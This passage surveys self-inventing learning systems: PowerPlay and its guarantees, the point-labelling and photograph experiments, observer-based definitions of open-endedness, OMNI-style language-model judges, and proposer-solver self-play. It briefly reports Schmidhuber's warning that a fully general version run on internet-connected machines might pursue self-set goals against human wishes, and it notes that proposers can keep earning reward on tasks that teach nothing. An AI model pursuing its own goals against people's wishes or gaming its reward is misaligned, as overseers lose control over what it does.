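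General skills also make new tasks harder to find, because the solver can already solve more of the proposed tasks, including ones it has no record of. Speeding up or shortening old solutions may then become the quickest way to make an acceptable improvement. Schmidhuber describes a tension between compressing the solver, which tends to make it more general, and searching for new tasks, which continually tests the limits of that generality. No separate rule balances the two, since the system takes whichever improvement it finds first.

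### Variant II allows some forgetting

Variant I rejects a brilliant new solver if it takes one step too many on a single recorded task. Variant II replaces this strict test with a total cost. Tasks no longer have limits of their own, but a common maximum time applies to all of them. One cost function that Schmidhuber suggests is

cost = L + α × (sum of t − r over all tasks on the list)

where L is the length of the solver in bits, t is the number of steps it needs for a task, and r is the reward for solving the task. If the solver fails, t is the maximum time and there is no reward. The number α sets the weight of time relative to length. The reward for self-made tasks should be larger than the maximum time, so that each solved task lowers the cost.

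The system compares the current solver with the changed one on the full list, including the new task. It accepts the change if the cost falls by more than a fixed minimum. In the following example, α is 1, the maximum time is 1,000 steps, the reward is 1,500 and the fixed minimum is 100. The current solver solves the recorded tasks A, B and C in 100 steps each but fails the new task D. All the changed solvers still solve A and B in 100 steps each and solve D in 200.

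| Solver | Length in bits | Task C | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2,000 | 100 steps | −1,200 | |
| Changed, slower on C | 2,050 | 400 steps | −3,150 | accepted |
| Changed, fails C | 2,050 | fails | −1,050 | rejected |
| Changed, fails C but shorter | 1,750 | fails | −1,350 | accepted |

In the last row, the system becomes able to solve D but can no longer solve C, and it saves 250 bits. It can solve three tasks on its list both before and after the change, even though the list has grown. Variant II therefore guarantees only that each accepted change lowers the total cost of the list at that moment, and the solver may lose the ability to solve any given task on it.

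As a compromise between the two variants, Schmidhuber suggests letting some old self-made tasks slow down as long as their total running time does not increase. Another compromise is to accept a change if the probability of losing any recorded task is below a fixed threshold.

### What Variant I guarantees

If the checks are exact, then after every completed round of Variant I, the new solver solves every recorded task within its limits, and the previous solver could not solve the latest task. The system therefore never records the same task twice. It also never returns to an earlier solver, because each earlier solver fails the task recorded right after it.

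The list therefore grows for as long as the system keeps completing rounds, but there is no guarantee that every round will finish. If some candidate can pass, the time-sharing search finds one within the bound derived above. Otherwise, the search runs forever, and in general the system cannot detect that it should stop.

The guarantee does not cover abilities that the system never recorded. Suppose a solver can add any two numbers of up to four digits, but its list contains only five sums. A candidate adds string reversal as a new task and makes room for the reversing routine by replacing the addition program with a table of the five recorded answers. The changed solver passes every test, so the list grows, but scope growth fails because the solver has lost nearly all of the 100 million sums it could do before.

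Losing an ability can even help the list grow. The old solver could work out 38 + 57, so the system could not have recorded this sum as a new task. The changed solver fails it, so a later round may accept it. The system can thus fill its list by relearning, piece by piece, a general ability it once had.

Schmidhuber writes that PowerPlay cannot forget previously learned skills. This is true if "skill" means a recorded task, but not if it means a general ability such as addition. A longer list of recorded tasks and a tight limit on the solver's size give general abilities some protection. A 5,000-bit solver has no room for a thousand separate ten-bit table entries, so if the list contains a thousand varied sums, the solver has to keep some rule for adding. That rule might still give wrong answers for sums that are not on the list.

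Schmidhuber compares PowerPlay to a growing series of axiom systems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent axiom system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, provided that a program can list the axioms. Mathematicians can add this statement as a new axiom. The stronger system still proves everything the old one did, but Gödel's result applies to it too, so they can repeat the step. PowerPlay's solver corresponds to a procedure for proving theorems, its recorded tasks to theorems the procedure has proved within a time limit, and each new task to a theorem it could not prove before.

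Gödel's series has scope growth because adding an axiom never removes a theorem, whether or not anyone has written that theorem down. PowerPlay may rewrite any part of the solver and protects only the tasks on its list, so it can forget how to solve others. The version of PowerPlay that freezes old code and only extends it is closer to Gödel's series. Gödel also gave a method for constructing the next unprovable statement, while PowerPlay has to search for its next task and may not find one.

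### What the user has to supply

A user who wants to run PowerPlay has to make five choices:

- The task space contains all the tasks that candidates may propose. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, every task is to move a robot arm to some target without bumping into anything. A system with this task space will never invent a sum.
- The solver space contains all permitted solvers, such as every setting of the weights in a fixed neural network or every valid program in a language like Java.
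- The program space contains the possible candidates. Their language may include whole learning algorithms as single instructions, so that a very short candidate can train a network.
- The prior gives each candidate its weight and so its share of the search time.
- The starting solver determines which tasks are new in the first round.

Schmidhuber stresses that PowerPlay's behaviour depends on these spaces and on the search algorithm. If all are fully general, he sees few limits on what the system might do apart from those of computation itself. He advises against running such a version on computers that are connected to the internet and might also control physical devices, because the goals it sets itself might conflict with what people want.

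The prior matters most for the order of discovery. Changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, but in this search each extra bit doubles the time. If the deeper pair needs only 20 bits in another language, a system using that language finds it as quickly as the easy one, and may then develop quite differently from a system using the original language.

A language model could supply a much better prior than program length. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) notes that large language models can encode probability distributions over programs, and restates Levin's guarantees for them. Ren and colleagues point out that older self-improving systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, and that language models greatly reduce the number of changes worth trying. If a model gave the deeper pair a weight of 2^-25 instead of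 2^-40, the bound on the search would shrink by a factor of about 33,000, not counting the time the model takes. The model would also favour tasks similar to those in its training data, so what people have found interesting would shape what the system invents.

Schmidhuber suggests that a candidate could also use the current solver to find a promising pair, by giving it a description of the search problem. The pair would still have to pass the usual checks, so a bad pair would waste time but could not damage the list.

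### Hard and valuable tasks may have to wait

Schmidhuber concedes that PowerPlay's greedy search may sacrifice a large gain later for a small gain now. In the example above, the system could find about a million easy pairs in the 26 days that the deeper pair would take. It won't reach the deeper pair as long as each round contains one that is quicker to find, and because T starts small again in each round, earlier searching doesn't bring the deeper pair any closer. The acceptance test also doesn't measure how useful a task is. The deeper pair might contain a method that makes thousands of later tasks easy, but the search would give it no extra time for that. The ideal agent of the compression theory would weigh such future gains against the immediate ones.

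Schmidhuber replies that the system should soon run out of easy tasks, because the solver has limited capacity and each general skill makes many untried tasks solvable. Easy tasks may also supply code that brings the deeper pair within reach. Both effects are plausible, but neither limits how long the deeper pair could be delayed, especially if the solver is a lookup table with plenty of storage.

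He lists two further drawbacks compared with the compression theory. First, PowerPlay may discard most of the agent's experience and keep only the tasks it has solved. The designer could instead store the full history and let the system propose tasks of the form "compress this history further". Second, Variant I only distinguishes between passing and failing, while compression progress measures how much the agent has learned. Variant II partly makes up for this, since larger reductions in time or length lower the cost more. But the system still accepts the first change that lowers the cost enough, even if searching slightly longer would have found a better one.

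Planning ahead may not fix the delay, because ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with rewards that shrink as the agent learns. But a user who already knows of a valuable hard task can avoid the delay by adding that task to the list. The search then only has to find a solver for it, though this could still take weeks.

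## What PowerPlay invented when it was run

Schmidhuber left several questions about PowerPlay to be answered by experiment, including whether the solver would reuse old code and whether new tasks would become harder to find. The published runs are small. *Continually adding self-invented problems to the repertoire* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and colleagues, 2012) presented first results at a conference in San Diego. A longer paper by Srivastava and colleagues details two experiments, one in which a network labels points in a square and another in which a network moves a small window around a photograph.

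### Labelling points in a square

The solver in the labelling experiment is a small neural network that labels every point of a square 0 or 1. A task is one point and the label it should get. Each candidate is a string of bits. If the first bit is 0, the candidate is an attempt to simplify the network by shrinking its weights. If the first bit is 1, the other bits pick a point from a fixed pseudorandom sequence. The required label for that point is the opposite of the one the network currently gives, so the old solver fails every new task.

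The candidate then trains the network on all recorded points plus the new one, and succeeds if the network labels them all correctly. Shorter candidates get more time, as in Levin's method. When the search reaches a maximum length of 12 bits, a 4-bit candidate gets 2^(12−4) = 256 steps. Passing one point forward or backward through the network takes one step, so a round of training on 20 points takes 40 steps and the candidate has time for six rounds. With 100 points, it has time for only one.

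Srivastava and colleagues plotted the network's labels over the whole square after each new task. The drive to simplify first produced a straight boundary between the two labels. After a few tasks the boundary began to bend, and it became more crooked as the list grew. They regard this change as a new developmental stage, like those that psychologists describe in children. They explain that the system first takes tasks compatible with a straight boundary because these are quicker to find and check. But each new point conflicts with the current boundary, so a straight line becomes harder to keep.

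The pictures show that PowerPlay goes from simple to complicated solvers without a teacher. But nothing outside the system determines which labels are right, so the crooked boundary records more decisions than the straight one without describing anything better. The team also argues that search times need not grow, because each new solution starts from the old weights. However, it gives no timings for this experiment, and each training round does take more computation as the list grows.

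### A network that decides when to stop

For the photograph, the team used a recurrent network, in which neurons can pass signals back to earlier neurons, so that it can run for many steps like a computer program. The network was self-delimiting, a type that Schmidhuber designed partly for PowerPlay and described in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012). "Self-delimiting" means that the program determines where it ends. One special neuron stops the computation when its activation exceeds a threshold. If that never happens, the network runs until the time limit.

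Most of the other neurons compete in groups of four. At each step, only the neuron with the highest activation in a group switches on and passes a signal to others, so a task may leave large parts of the network idle. The software records which connections carry a signal during a run, so PowerPlay can re-test only the tasks that a change might affect. It also resets only the parts that were active, which takes no longer than the run. Schmidhuber had very large networks in mind, such as one with a billion neurons and a trillion connections, where a single task might use a tiny fraction of the network.

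The network in the experiment had 80 competing neurons and 1,120 connections. Its input came from a window of 81 by 81 pixels on a photo of the city of Lugano. The team calls this window a fovea, after the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. It supplied 25 numbers, each the average brightness of one area. The areas measured 3 by 3 pixels at the centre and were larger towards the edge. Four of the network's outputs could move the window up, down, left or right, and four more set the length of the move at 3, 9, 27 or 81 pixels. If none of those last four was strong enough, the window moved by one pixel.

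### How the system made up a task

Each task started as a few numbers between 0 and 1, which a candidate's bits encoded. The network received them as constant extra inputs, so that it could tell one task from another. The search then went as follows:

1. Run the current network with the new numbers. If it halts in time, reject the task as already solvable.
2. Otherwise, change between one and fifteen weights at random.
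3. Accept the task if the changed network halts on the new numbers and still reaches the stored result on every recorded task. If not, undo the changes and try others until the candidate's time runs out.

The result of a run was the activation of three designated neurons when the network halted. To invent a task, the system searched for an input on which the old network kept running and a changed network halted. Whatever values the three neurons had at that point became the goal, which all later networks had to reproduce, so the system set the goal only after finding a solution. This fits PowerPlay's definition, which lets a candidate do its jobs in any order, but it is much less than most people would mean by inventing a problem. The time allowed for the first check was also random, up to half of the candidate's budget, so some "unsolvable" tasks may only have been slow.

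About half of the search time went into simplifying the network. A simplification succeeded if it either reduced the sum of the squared weights by at least a thousandth without increasing the total use of connections over all recorded tasks, or reduced this use without increasing that sum. A single task could become slower as long as total connection use did not rise.

Random changes to the weights replaced the systematic program search described in the PowerPlay paper. That paper's bound on search time therefore does not apply, because it assumes that the search tries every possible change to the solver in a fixed order.

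### Eight hours on a personal computer

The paper reports one run in detail and says that many others gave consistent results.

| Photograph experiment | |
|---|---|
| Running time | 8 hours on a standard PC |
| Accepted changes | 340 |
| New tasks | 67 |
| Simplifications of the network | 273 |
| Longest new sequence | 27 steps |
| Connections used for a typical task | about 600 of 1,120 |
| Weights changed for a new task | 2.9 on average |

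The system found a new task about every seven minutes, including time spent on simplification. Each task was a sequence of window movements that ended in a certain internal state. Srivastava and colleagues can state exactly which inputs and results define each task, but they admit that what the network learned may be hard to interpret. They compare this to parents who watch a baby play but have no access to its internal state.

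As the run went on, the network tended to use fewer connections for the first five tasks. For six selected tasks, it also tended to send output to the window in fewer steps. The team concludes that the network built internal representations of its interaction with the photo. But the network may have learned less about the photo than about how to produce a stored answer. The re-test compares only the final values of three neurons, and the photo never changes, so the network can drop a movement whenever it reaches the same values without it.

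### Did the network reuse what it had learned?

Srivastava and colleagues infer a lot of reuse because a typical task used about 600 connections, while the system changed fewer than three to learn it. If every number of changes from one to fifteen were equally likely, an attempt would change eight weights on average. Successful attempts changed far fewer, which the team convincingly explains by noting that small changes disturb fewer old tasks and take less time to check.

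Whether this amounts to reusing skills is less certain. A connection counts as used whenever it carries a signal, and in a randomly wired network many connections will do so whatever the task. About 110 connections, mainly those leading from the inputs, were active in every recorded task. Showing that the network reused skills would have required comparing how it learned a task with and without the earlier ones, or finding a group of connections that did the same job in several tasks, and the team did neither.

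The figures also suggest that tracking connections saved less work here than Schmidhuber had hoped it would in very large networks. If a task uses 600 of 1,120 connections, the chance that it uses none of three randomly chosen ones is about (520/1,120)^3, or 10%. Three random changes would therefore require re-testing about 90% of the list. The saving is large only if the changes affect rarely used connections. The search should tend to favor such changes, and the team observed that different tasks could come to share fewer connections over time. But the paper does not report how many tasks the system actually re-tested.

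### Search effort over time

Schmidhuber predicted in 2011 that the system would find it harder and harder to invent new tasks without forgetting old ones, and called for experiments on this. The paper does not measure search time per new task, so it cannot confirm or refute the prediction. Its claim that search time need not grow in proportion to the list of tasks is based on the small number of changed weights.

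The published counts weakly suggest that PowerPlay found new tasks less often as the run went on. New tasks made up 50 of the first 227 accepted changes (22%) but only 17 of the remaining 113 (15%). With numbers this small the difference could be chance, and the counts do not show how long each search took. The system was still finding new tasks late in the run, and eight hours was too short to show whether it would eventually stop.

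Some candidates failed because the old network already halted on the newly proposed numbers, which showed that it could do something with an input outside its list. A rising share of such rejections would have been a sign of generalization, but the paper does not give the share.

Neither experiment included user-provided tasks. Srivastava and colleagues left for future work the hypothesis that running PowerPlay for a while helps a system solve many such tasks faster. They also did not compare PowerPlay with a simpler method, such as proposing random tasks and training on all of them. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can run on ordinary hardware and retain the ability to solve its recorded tasks, but not that its way of choosing tasks is a good one.

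### Schmidhuber's later designs

*On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) returned to combining a controller with a world model. The controller can send signals into the model and read its responses, and learns for itself how to use them. If the model has learned to predict videos of people putting toys into boxes, a controller that has to make a robot do the same may learn faster by using the model than by starting from scratch, even though the robot's arms differ from human ones. Users set some of the tasks and the system invents others.

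The controller also earns a reward for compression progress. Schmidhuber borrows PowerPlay's record-keeping to reduce the checking needed after each change to the model. The model tracks which of its parts encode which stretches of history, so the system re-checks only the stretches affected by the change. Because checking time counts against the controller, it should learn to choose experiments whose benefits are quick to verify. The report leaves experimental results to separate papers.

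*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) merges the controller and the model into a single network called ONE. To learn a new task, the system trains a copy of ONE by trial and error, and this copy may lose old skills. The system also trains a second copy, taken from ONE before any training, in case earlier learning hinders the new task. Once either copy succeeds, the system stores a record of that copy's inputs and actions. It then retrains ONE by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce this record and those of all older skills that still seem useful.

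For example, one copy might learn to go to the north-east corner of a maze while ignoring the spoken command, and another might learn to go to the north-west corner. ONE is then retrained on both records along with the commands, and can learn which command goes with which corner without entering the maze again.

This approach can use the efficient training methods that had made large neural networks successful, but it gives up PowerPlay's central guarantee. PowerPlay rejects a changed solver that fails a recorded task, whereas ONE keeps whatever the retraining produces. Schmidhuber concedes that a limited period of retraining will not preserve old skills perfectly, but he expects repeated rounds to improve them. He mentions tracking the weights used for each task as a way to test for forgetting.

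ONE also does not need to invent anything. Schmidhuber mostly discusses tasks that a user supplies, and describes a simple way to order them. The system spends a fixed time on each task and skips those it cannot solve. If it has solved any, it tries the rest again, and if it has solved none, it doubles the time. It stops when every task is solved. Like the 2015 report, the ONE report contains no experiments.

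### Experiments after 2012

Herrmann and colleagues came closer to measuring how invention changes over time, although their system rewards surprise and does not protect a list of recorded tasks. In a simulated force field, the experiments it invented grew longer during training, averaged over 30 runs, despite a penalty for each time step. The predictor also predicted the results of new experiments more accurately, which suggests that the controller was running out of short experiments with surprising outcomes.

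In a separate set-up without any environment, the information gained from each new experiment fell steadily after a short initial phase. The team notes that this is partly because each additional experiment makes up a smaller share of the predictor's training data. It describes both set-ups as initial steps and warns that generating a network's weights directly may not work well for large networks.

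No large-scale run of the original PowerPlay algorithm appears to have been published. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) mentions PowerPlay among earlier methods for automatically building a curriculum of tasks, and describes it as a different way to search continually for new ones. POET evolves varied environments while optimizing solutions to them, and tries to transfer solutions between environments. Zhao and colleagues also cite PowerPlay, but their language model learns from rewards for proposing and solving tasks, without searching for solver changes that keep every recorded task solvable.

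## Output that stays novel and learnable to an observer

In the compression theory, a pattern is new if the learning system's own compressor has yet to find it, and in PowerPlay, a task is new if the system's own solver still fails it. Hughes and colleagues instead rely on an observer who watches the system's output, and they call the system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact is any item the system produces over time, such as a task, a game strategy or an aircraft design.

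An informal example is a research student who follows another lab's papers. The papers are novel if every future paper is followed by a later one that would surprise the student even more, given what the student knows today. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder. The papers are learnable if reading the earlier ones helps the student predict the later ones.

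### The two conditions

Suppose the observer has seen the artifacts up to time t and uses them to predict a later artifact, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far the prediction is from the actual artifact, and E stands for the average over any randomness in the output. The conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

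In the novelty condition, the observer's knowledge stays fixed at time t, and T′ is later than T. An artifact need not be harder to predict than the one before it, but every artifact must eventually be followed by a harder one. In the learnability condition, the artifact stays fixed while the observer's knowledge grows from t to t′. Each additional artifact the observer sees must improve the prediction.

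Novelty requires the loss to keep reaching new highs, but the loss can stay bounded. For example, highs of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on would satisfy the inequality forever without reaching 1.

In Hughes and colleagues' definition, the loss determines which features of an artifact matter, so there is no separate term for how interesting the artifact is. A student, for example, may ignore a paper's font but pay close attention to its method. The observer has to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, it could ignore the system's output, invent an interesting sequence of its own and declare the system open-ended.

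### Noise, repetition and a finished game

| Output | Novelty | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | fails | holds only while the observer is learning the odds |
| A repeating pattern | fails once the observer knows the pattern | fails at the same point |
| Strategies for a game that the system masters | fails after mastery | fails after mastery |

White noise fails on novelty because all future pictures are equally hard to predict. Hughes and colleagues still count it as learnable, because an observer who starts with the wrong odds predicts better for a while, until it knows the odds and its predictions stop improving. Their contrasting example is a television that keeps switching to a random channel with its own kind of noise. This fails on learnability because, although each switch may bring something new, the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

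If a screen keeps repeating the same 50 bits, an observer who has recognized the pattern predicts everything that follows with zero loss. The output then fails the novelty condition, which must hold for every t. It also fails the learnability condition, because the loss cannot fall below zero.

Suppose a program learns noughts and crosses by playing against itself, and the artifacts are its strategies at the end of each day of training. The early strategies may surprise an observer and help them predict later ones. Once the program plays perfectly and its strategy stops changing, an observer who has seen that strategy can predict every later one.

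Go is also a finite game, but a far larger one. Hughes and colleagues consider the Go program AlphaGo open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. They add that an oracle who knew perfect play and judged each strategy by its results against that play would find none of them novel.

### A growing table of noise passes the test

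The table of coin flips from the beginning, which gains ten random bits a day, meets both conditions if the system shows the observer the whole table each day. An observer who has seen the table on day t knows its first 10t bits and has to guess the other 10(T − t) bits of the table on day T. If the loss is the number of bits to guess, the first few values are:

| Observer has seen | Table on day 4 | Table on day 5 | Table on day 6 |
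|---|---|---|---|
| day 1 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| days 1–2 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| days 1–3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The loss increases along every row, as novelty requires, and decreases down every column, as learnability requires. The table is therefore open-ended for any observer with enough memory and a loss that counts every bit, even though it contains only noise. If the problem is that this observer chose a bad loss, then the loss has to exclude worthless output, and the definition leaves the choice of loss to the observer.

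*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* raises the related objection that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without learning anything that improves its performance. The paper's definition uses the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given average reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that this required information grows in proportion to time. A choice among 1,024 slot machines does not qualify, because ten bits are enough to identify the best one.

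The paper's example of an environment that qualifies resembles an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward, and only about one in six adds a positive amount. However many good switches the agent has found, it can earn more by finding another, which takes new information. The table of coin flips would fail this test because it earns no reward. Unlike the observer-based definition, this test requires someone to specify a reward.

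### Observers with limited memory or time

No real observer watches forever, so Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to a time horizon. A system is finitely open-ended if its output stays novel and learnable up to some horizon, and infinitely open-ended if this holds for any horizon. One of their examples is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so they take that as its horizon.

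Output can stop being learnable to an observer with limited memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order will keep finding surprising articles, and earlier articles will help with later ones. But once the reader's memory is full, they will start to forget what they learned earlier. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, however many articles they have read. In a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader may understand every article before running out of memory, and then the articles will stop being novel.

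Limited ability has a similar effect. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, surprises an average Go player earlier in its training than it surprises an expert. But at some point the average player can no longer work out what to learn from its play.

The learnability condition is also very strict as written, because a single article that makes a later one harder to predict violates it. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which the probability that a longer history fails to help must stay below a small number δ.

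An observer's limited computing time matters most when a program runs without randomness or outside input. An observer who knew the program and had unlimited time could compute all its future output, so nothing would be novel. An observer with less time may find both surprises and learnable patterns in the same output. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, separate from what that observer cannot predict.

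### A test without a method

The compression theory gives an agent a reward to pursue, and PowerPlay specifies a search for the next task. The observer-based definition provides only a test for a sequence, not a way to produce one. A finite record can refute learnability by showing that a longer history makes a prediction worse on average, but it can neither prove nor refute novelty, because a more surprising artifact might still come later. Researchers may instead argue from a system's design, as *ROTATE* (2025) does for a method of training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates.

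Hughes and colleagues leave open whether a system can optimize for open-endedness directly, but they suggest building a "proxy observer" into the system to guide what it produces. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) describes such a design, with a Creator that produces artifacts and an Appraiser that learns from them. The Creator's reward is the Appraiser's loss before learning minus its loss afterwards. As with compression progress, noise and familiar output get no reward, but here the reward depends on what the Appraiser learns, not what the Creator learns.

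### Asking a language model what is worth learning

A language model can also serve as the proxy observer. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) ask one which tasks are worth learning. An agent rewarded only for learning progress can keep improving at trivial variations, such as laying out the same cutlery in slightly different ways. They argue that hand-written formulas for what is interesting have always led to odd results once a system optimized for them. Language models, however, have trained on vast amounts of text in which people mention what they find interesting or boring.

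OMNI estimates which tasks the agent can currently learn by regularly testing it and comparing its recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average. If the two differ, the agent is improving or forgetting, so it practices that task more. A language model then receives a list of tasks the agent does well and labels other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the practice weight of each boring task by 0.001.

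The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which players collect materials and make tools. The team counted 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood. It also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians.

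| How the system chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46 for learning progress alone, although it rarely practised them. The language model, GPT-3, did almost as well as a judge built to give the right labels. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and most were obvious repeats. The experiment shows that skipping near-duplicates helps and that GPT-3 can recognize them, but not that it can recognize a valuable task of an unfamiliar kind.

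*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model writes each task as a program that defines a simulated world, a reward and a check for success. In another query, the model compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it is not interestingly different. In one short run with a simulated robot, agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model rejected one. After an agent failed an obstacle course, the system produced an easier one with fewer obstacles.

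Removing the requests for interesting tasks and the later check made the tasks less varied. The full system also solved a larger number of interesting tasks, but a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so this second result is partly circular.

Two papers from 2026 use similar judges for other purposes. In *TerraLingua*, a language model scores each artifact from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with all earlier ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues use a judge to keep invented theorems clearly stated and relevant to a set of unsolved ones. Without it, more than 80% of the invented theorems eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". The judge raised the estimated final share of solved problems only from 65.5% to 67.1%, and the team advises caution about differences below 1.1%.

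### How well do the models match human judgement?

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to rate how interesting they found problems from mathematics competitions. The best models' average ratings matched those of people about as closely as one half of the human group matched the other. On problems that language models had written, however, the best model's ratings correlated with human ones at only 0.34, which could be chance. This is a bad sign for systems like OMNI-EPIC, in which a model judges tasks that a model wrote. The reasoning models also rated interest and difficulty nearly the same, while people distinguished the two much more.

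*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared models' judgements with mathematicians' choices, using a large library of computer-checked proofs. Given only the statements, a language model ranked a theorem that contributors had listed as a main result above an unlisted one in 76% of pairs. A formula based on simple features, such as proof length, did so in 78%. The language model was weaker at distinguishing a theorem from close variants. With trivial variants removed, it ranked the original first in 45% of cases, compared with 26% for random guessing. Its judgements of new definitions were barely better than chance.

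In a separate test on research papers, the model had to pick out the results that authors mentioned in their introductions. It did slightly better on papers that appeared after its release than on earlier ones, so it was not simply remembering famous results.

### Would a machine learn from what interests people?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that even a perfect model of human interest might be the wrong guide. They accept that OMNI works in practice, but argue that people and machines learn differently and start from different knowledge, so a machine won't necessarily learn from what teaches a person. A language model also has no special access to what it can still learn. In fields people have never explored, it may be unable to distinguish promising directions from dead ends. They allow that all general intelligences might eventually find the same things interesting, but see no reason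 to assume current models are already close to that point.

The best reply is that OMNI measures what the agent can learn on the agent itself and uses the language model only to judge what is worth learning. If the aim is to produce things that people value, human judgement is the right one to use, and Hughes and colleagues regard humans as the most important observers for AI research. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a judge could go well beyond human data if it saw a growing archive of discoveries, though they have not tested this.

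This reply works for only one kind of mistake. If the judge approves a task that the agent cannot learn, the success rate stays flat and OMNI soon moves on to other tasks. But if the judge rejects a task that would have taught the agent a lot, the agent hardly ever practises it in OMNI, and OMNI-EPIC discards it before any training. Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the judge with human feedback, but this would not help where people share the judge's mistake. Bailey and colleagues suggest training the judge on which invented problems led to a solution. This would reveal wrongly rejected tasks only if the system trained on some of them anyway.

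## Language models that set each other problems of middling difficulty

Most language models that have set their own problems since 2025 rate those problems by how often the solver succeeds, rather than by asking a judge what is worth learning. A proposer writes a task, the solver makes several attempts, and a checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The proposer earns a reward if some attempts succeed and others fail, while the solver earns one for each correct answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats. The checker can be a Python interpreter, a proof verifier or, for open-ended tasks in *J-Zero* (2026), a trained judge.

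Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, uses one model as both proposer and solver. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer runs each proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs in two runs. To encourage variety, the proposer's prompt includes some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to create a different one.

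*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one model in turn. The first copy writes mathematics questions, and the second answers each of them ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, since no program works out the right one. In each round the first copy writes 8,000 questions, and the second trains only on those where the most common answer appears three to seven times out of ten.

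### Two reward formulas

Let s be the share of attempts that succeed. In R-Zero, an attempt succeeds if it gives the most common answer. The proposer's reward is

- in Absolute Zero, 1 − s if s lies strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise 0;
- in R-Zero, 1 − 2 × |s − 1/2|, before a penalty for repetition.

| Solve rate s | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
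| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's average reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four, although the highest single reward goes to a task solved in exactly one of eight attempts. The two differ because the measured solve rate is only an estimate. If the solver's true chance of success is p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^8, and the proposer then earns no reward. The proposer's average reward is therefore (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is 0.53 for p = 1/8, 0.65 for p = 1/4 and 0.50 for p = 1/2.

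R-Zero's formula measures agreement among the solver's answers, which can differ from correctness. If five of ten attempts give the same wrong answer and the other five all differ from one another, the question earns the full reward even if the solver never found the right answer.

### The case for middling difficulty

A proposer rewarded based on solve rates only needs a count of the solver's successes, not a compressor, proofs or a model of an observer. In some systems the solver trains on the same attempts, so counting successes adds almost no computation. The reward also changes as the solver improves. Once the solver has mastered a kind of task, its solve rate reaches 1 and the proposer has to write a different kind to be rewarded.

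Common training methods also favour problems of middling difficulty. They compare several attempts at the same task, and make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all attempts get the same mark, none can be favoured over the others. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each one succeeds. With eight attempts, it is below 1% for p = 1/2, about 34% for p = 1/8 and 92% for p = 1/100.

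Their own system, which trains agents on long tasks in simulated environments, also gives the proposer the highest reward at a solve rate of one half. The proposer first explores the environment and carries out the task itself, which shows that the task is possible. Solvers that fail still get partial credit for the steps they complete, so they can learn from tasks that would otherwise be too hard.

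A middling solve rate does not show that the solver can improve. Suppose a program scrambles its input by a fixed but very complicated rule and prints 0 or 1. It always gives the same output for the same input, so it passes Absolute Zero's check that programs are deterministic. A solver that cannot follow the rule will guess right about half the time, however long it trains, and the proposer can keep earning rewards for such tasks. A reward for compression progress would stop, because the solver would not be making any progress.

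### How this departs from PowerPlay

PowerPlay accepts a task only if the old solver fails it, whereas here a task that the solver always fails earns the proposer nothing. The method depends on some randomness in the solver's answers, because if a solver gave the same answer on every attempt, all solve rates would be 0 or 1 and the proposer would never earn a reward. Bailey and colleagues found that under one common training method, the solver's answers became nearly identical across attempts, solve rates piled up at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The solver ended up no better than it would have been without invented problems.

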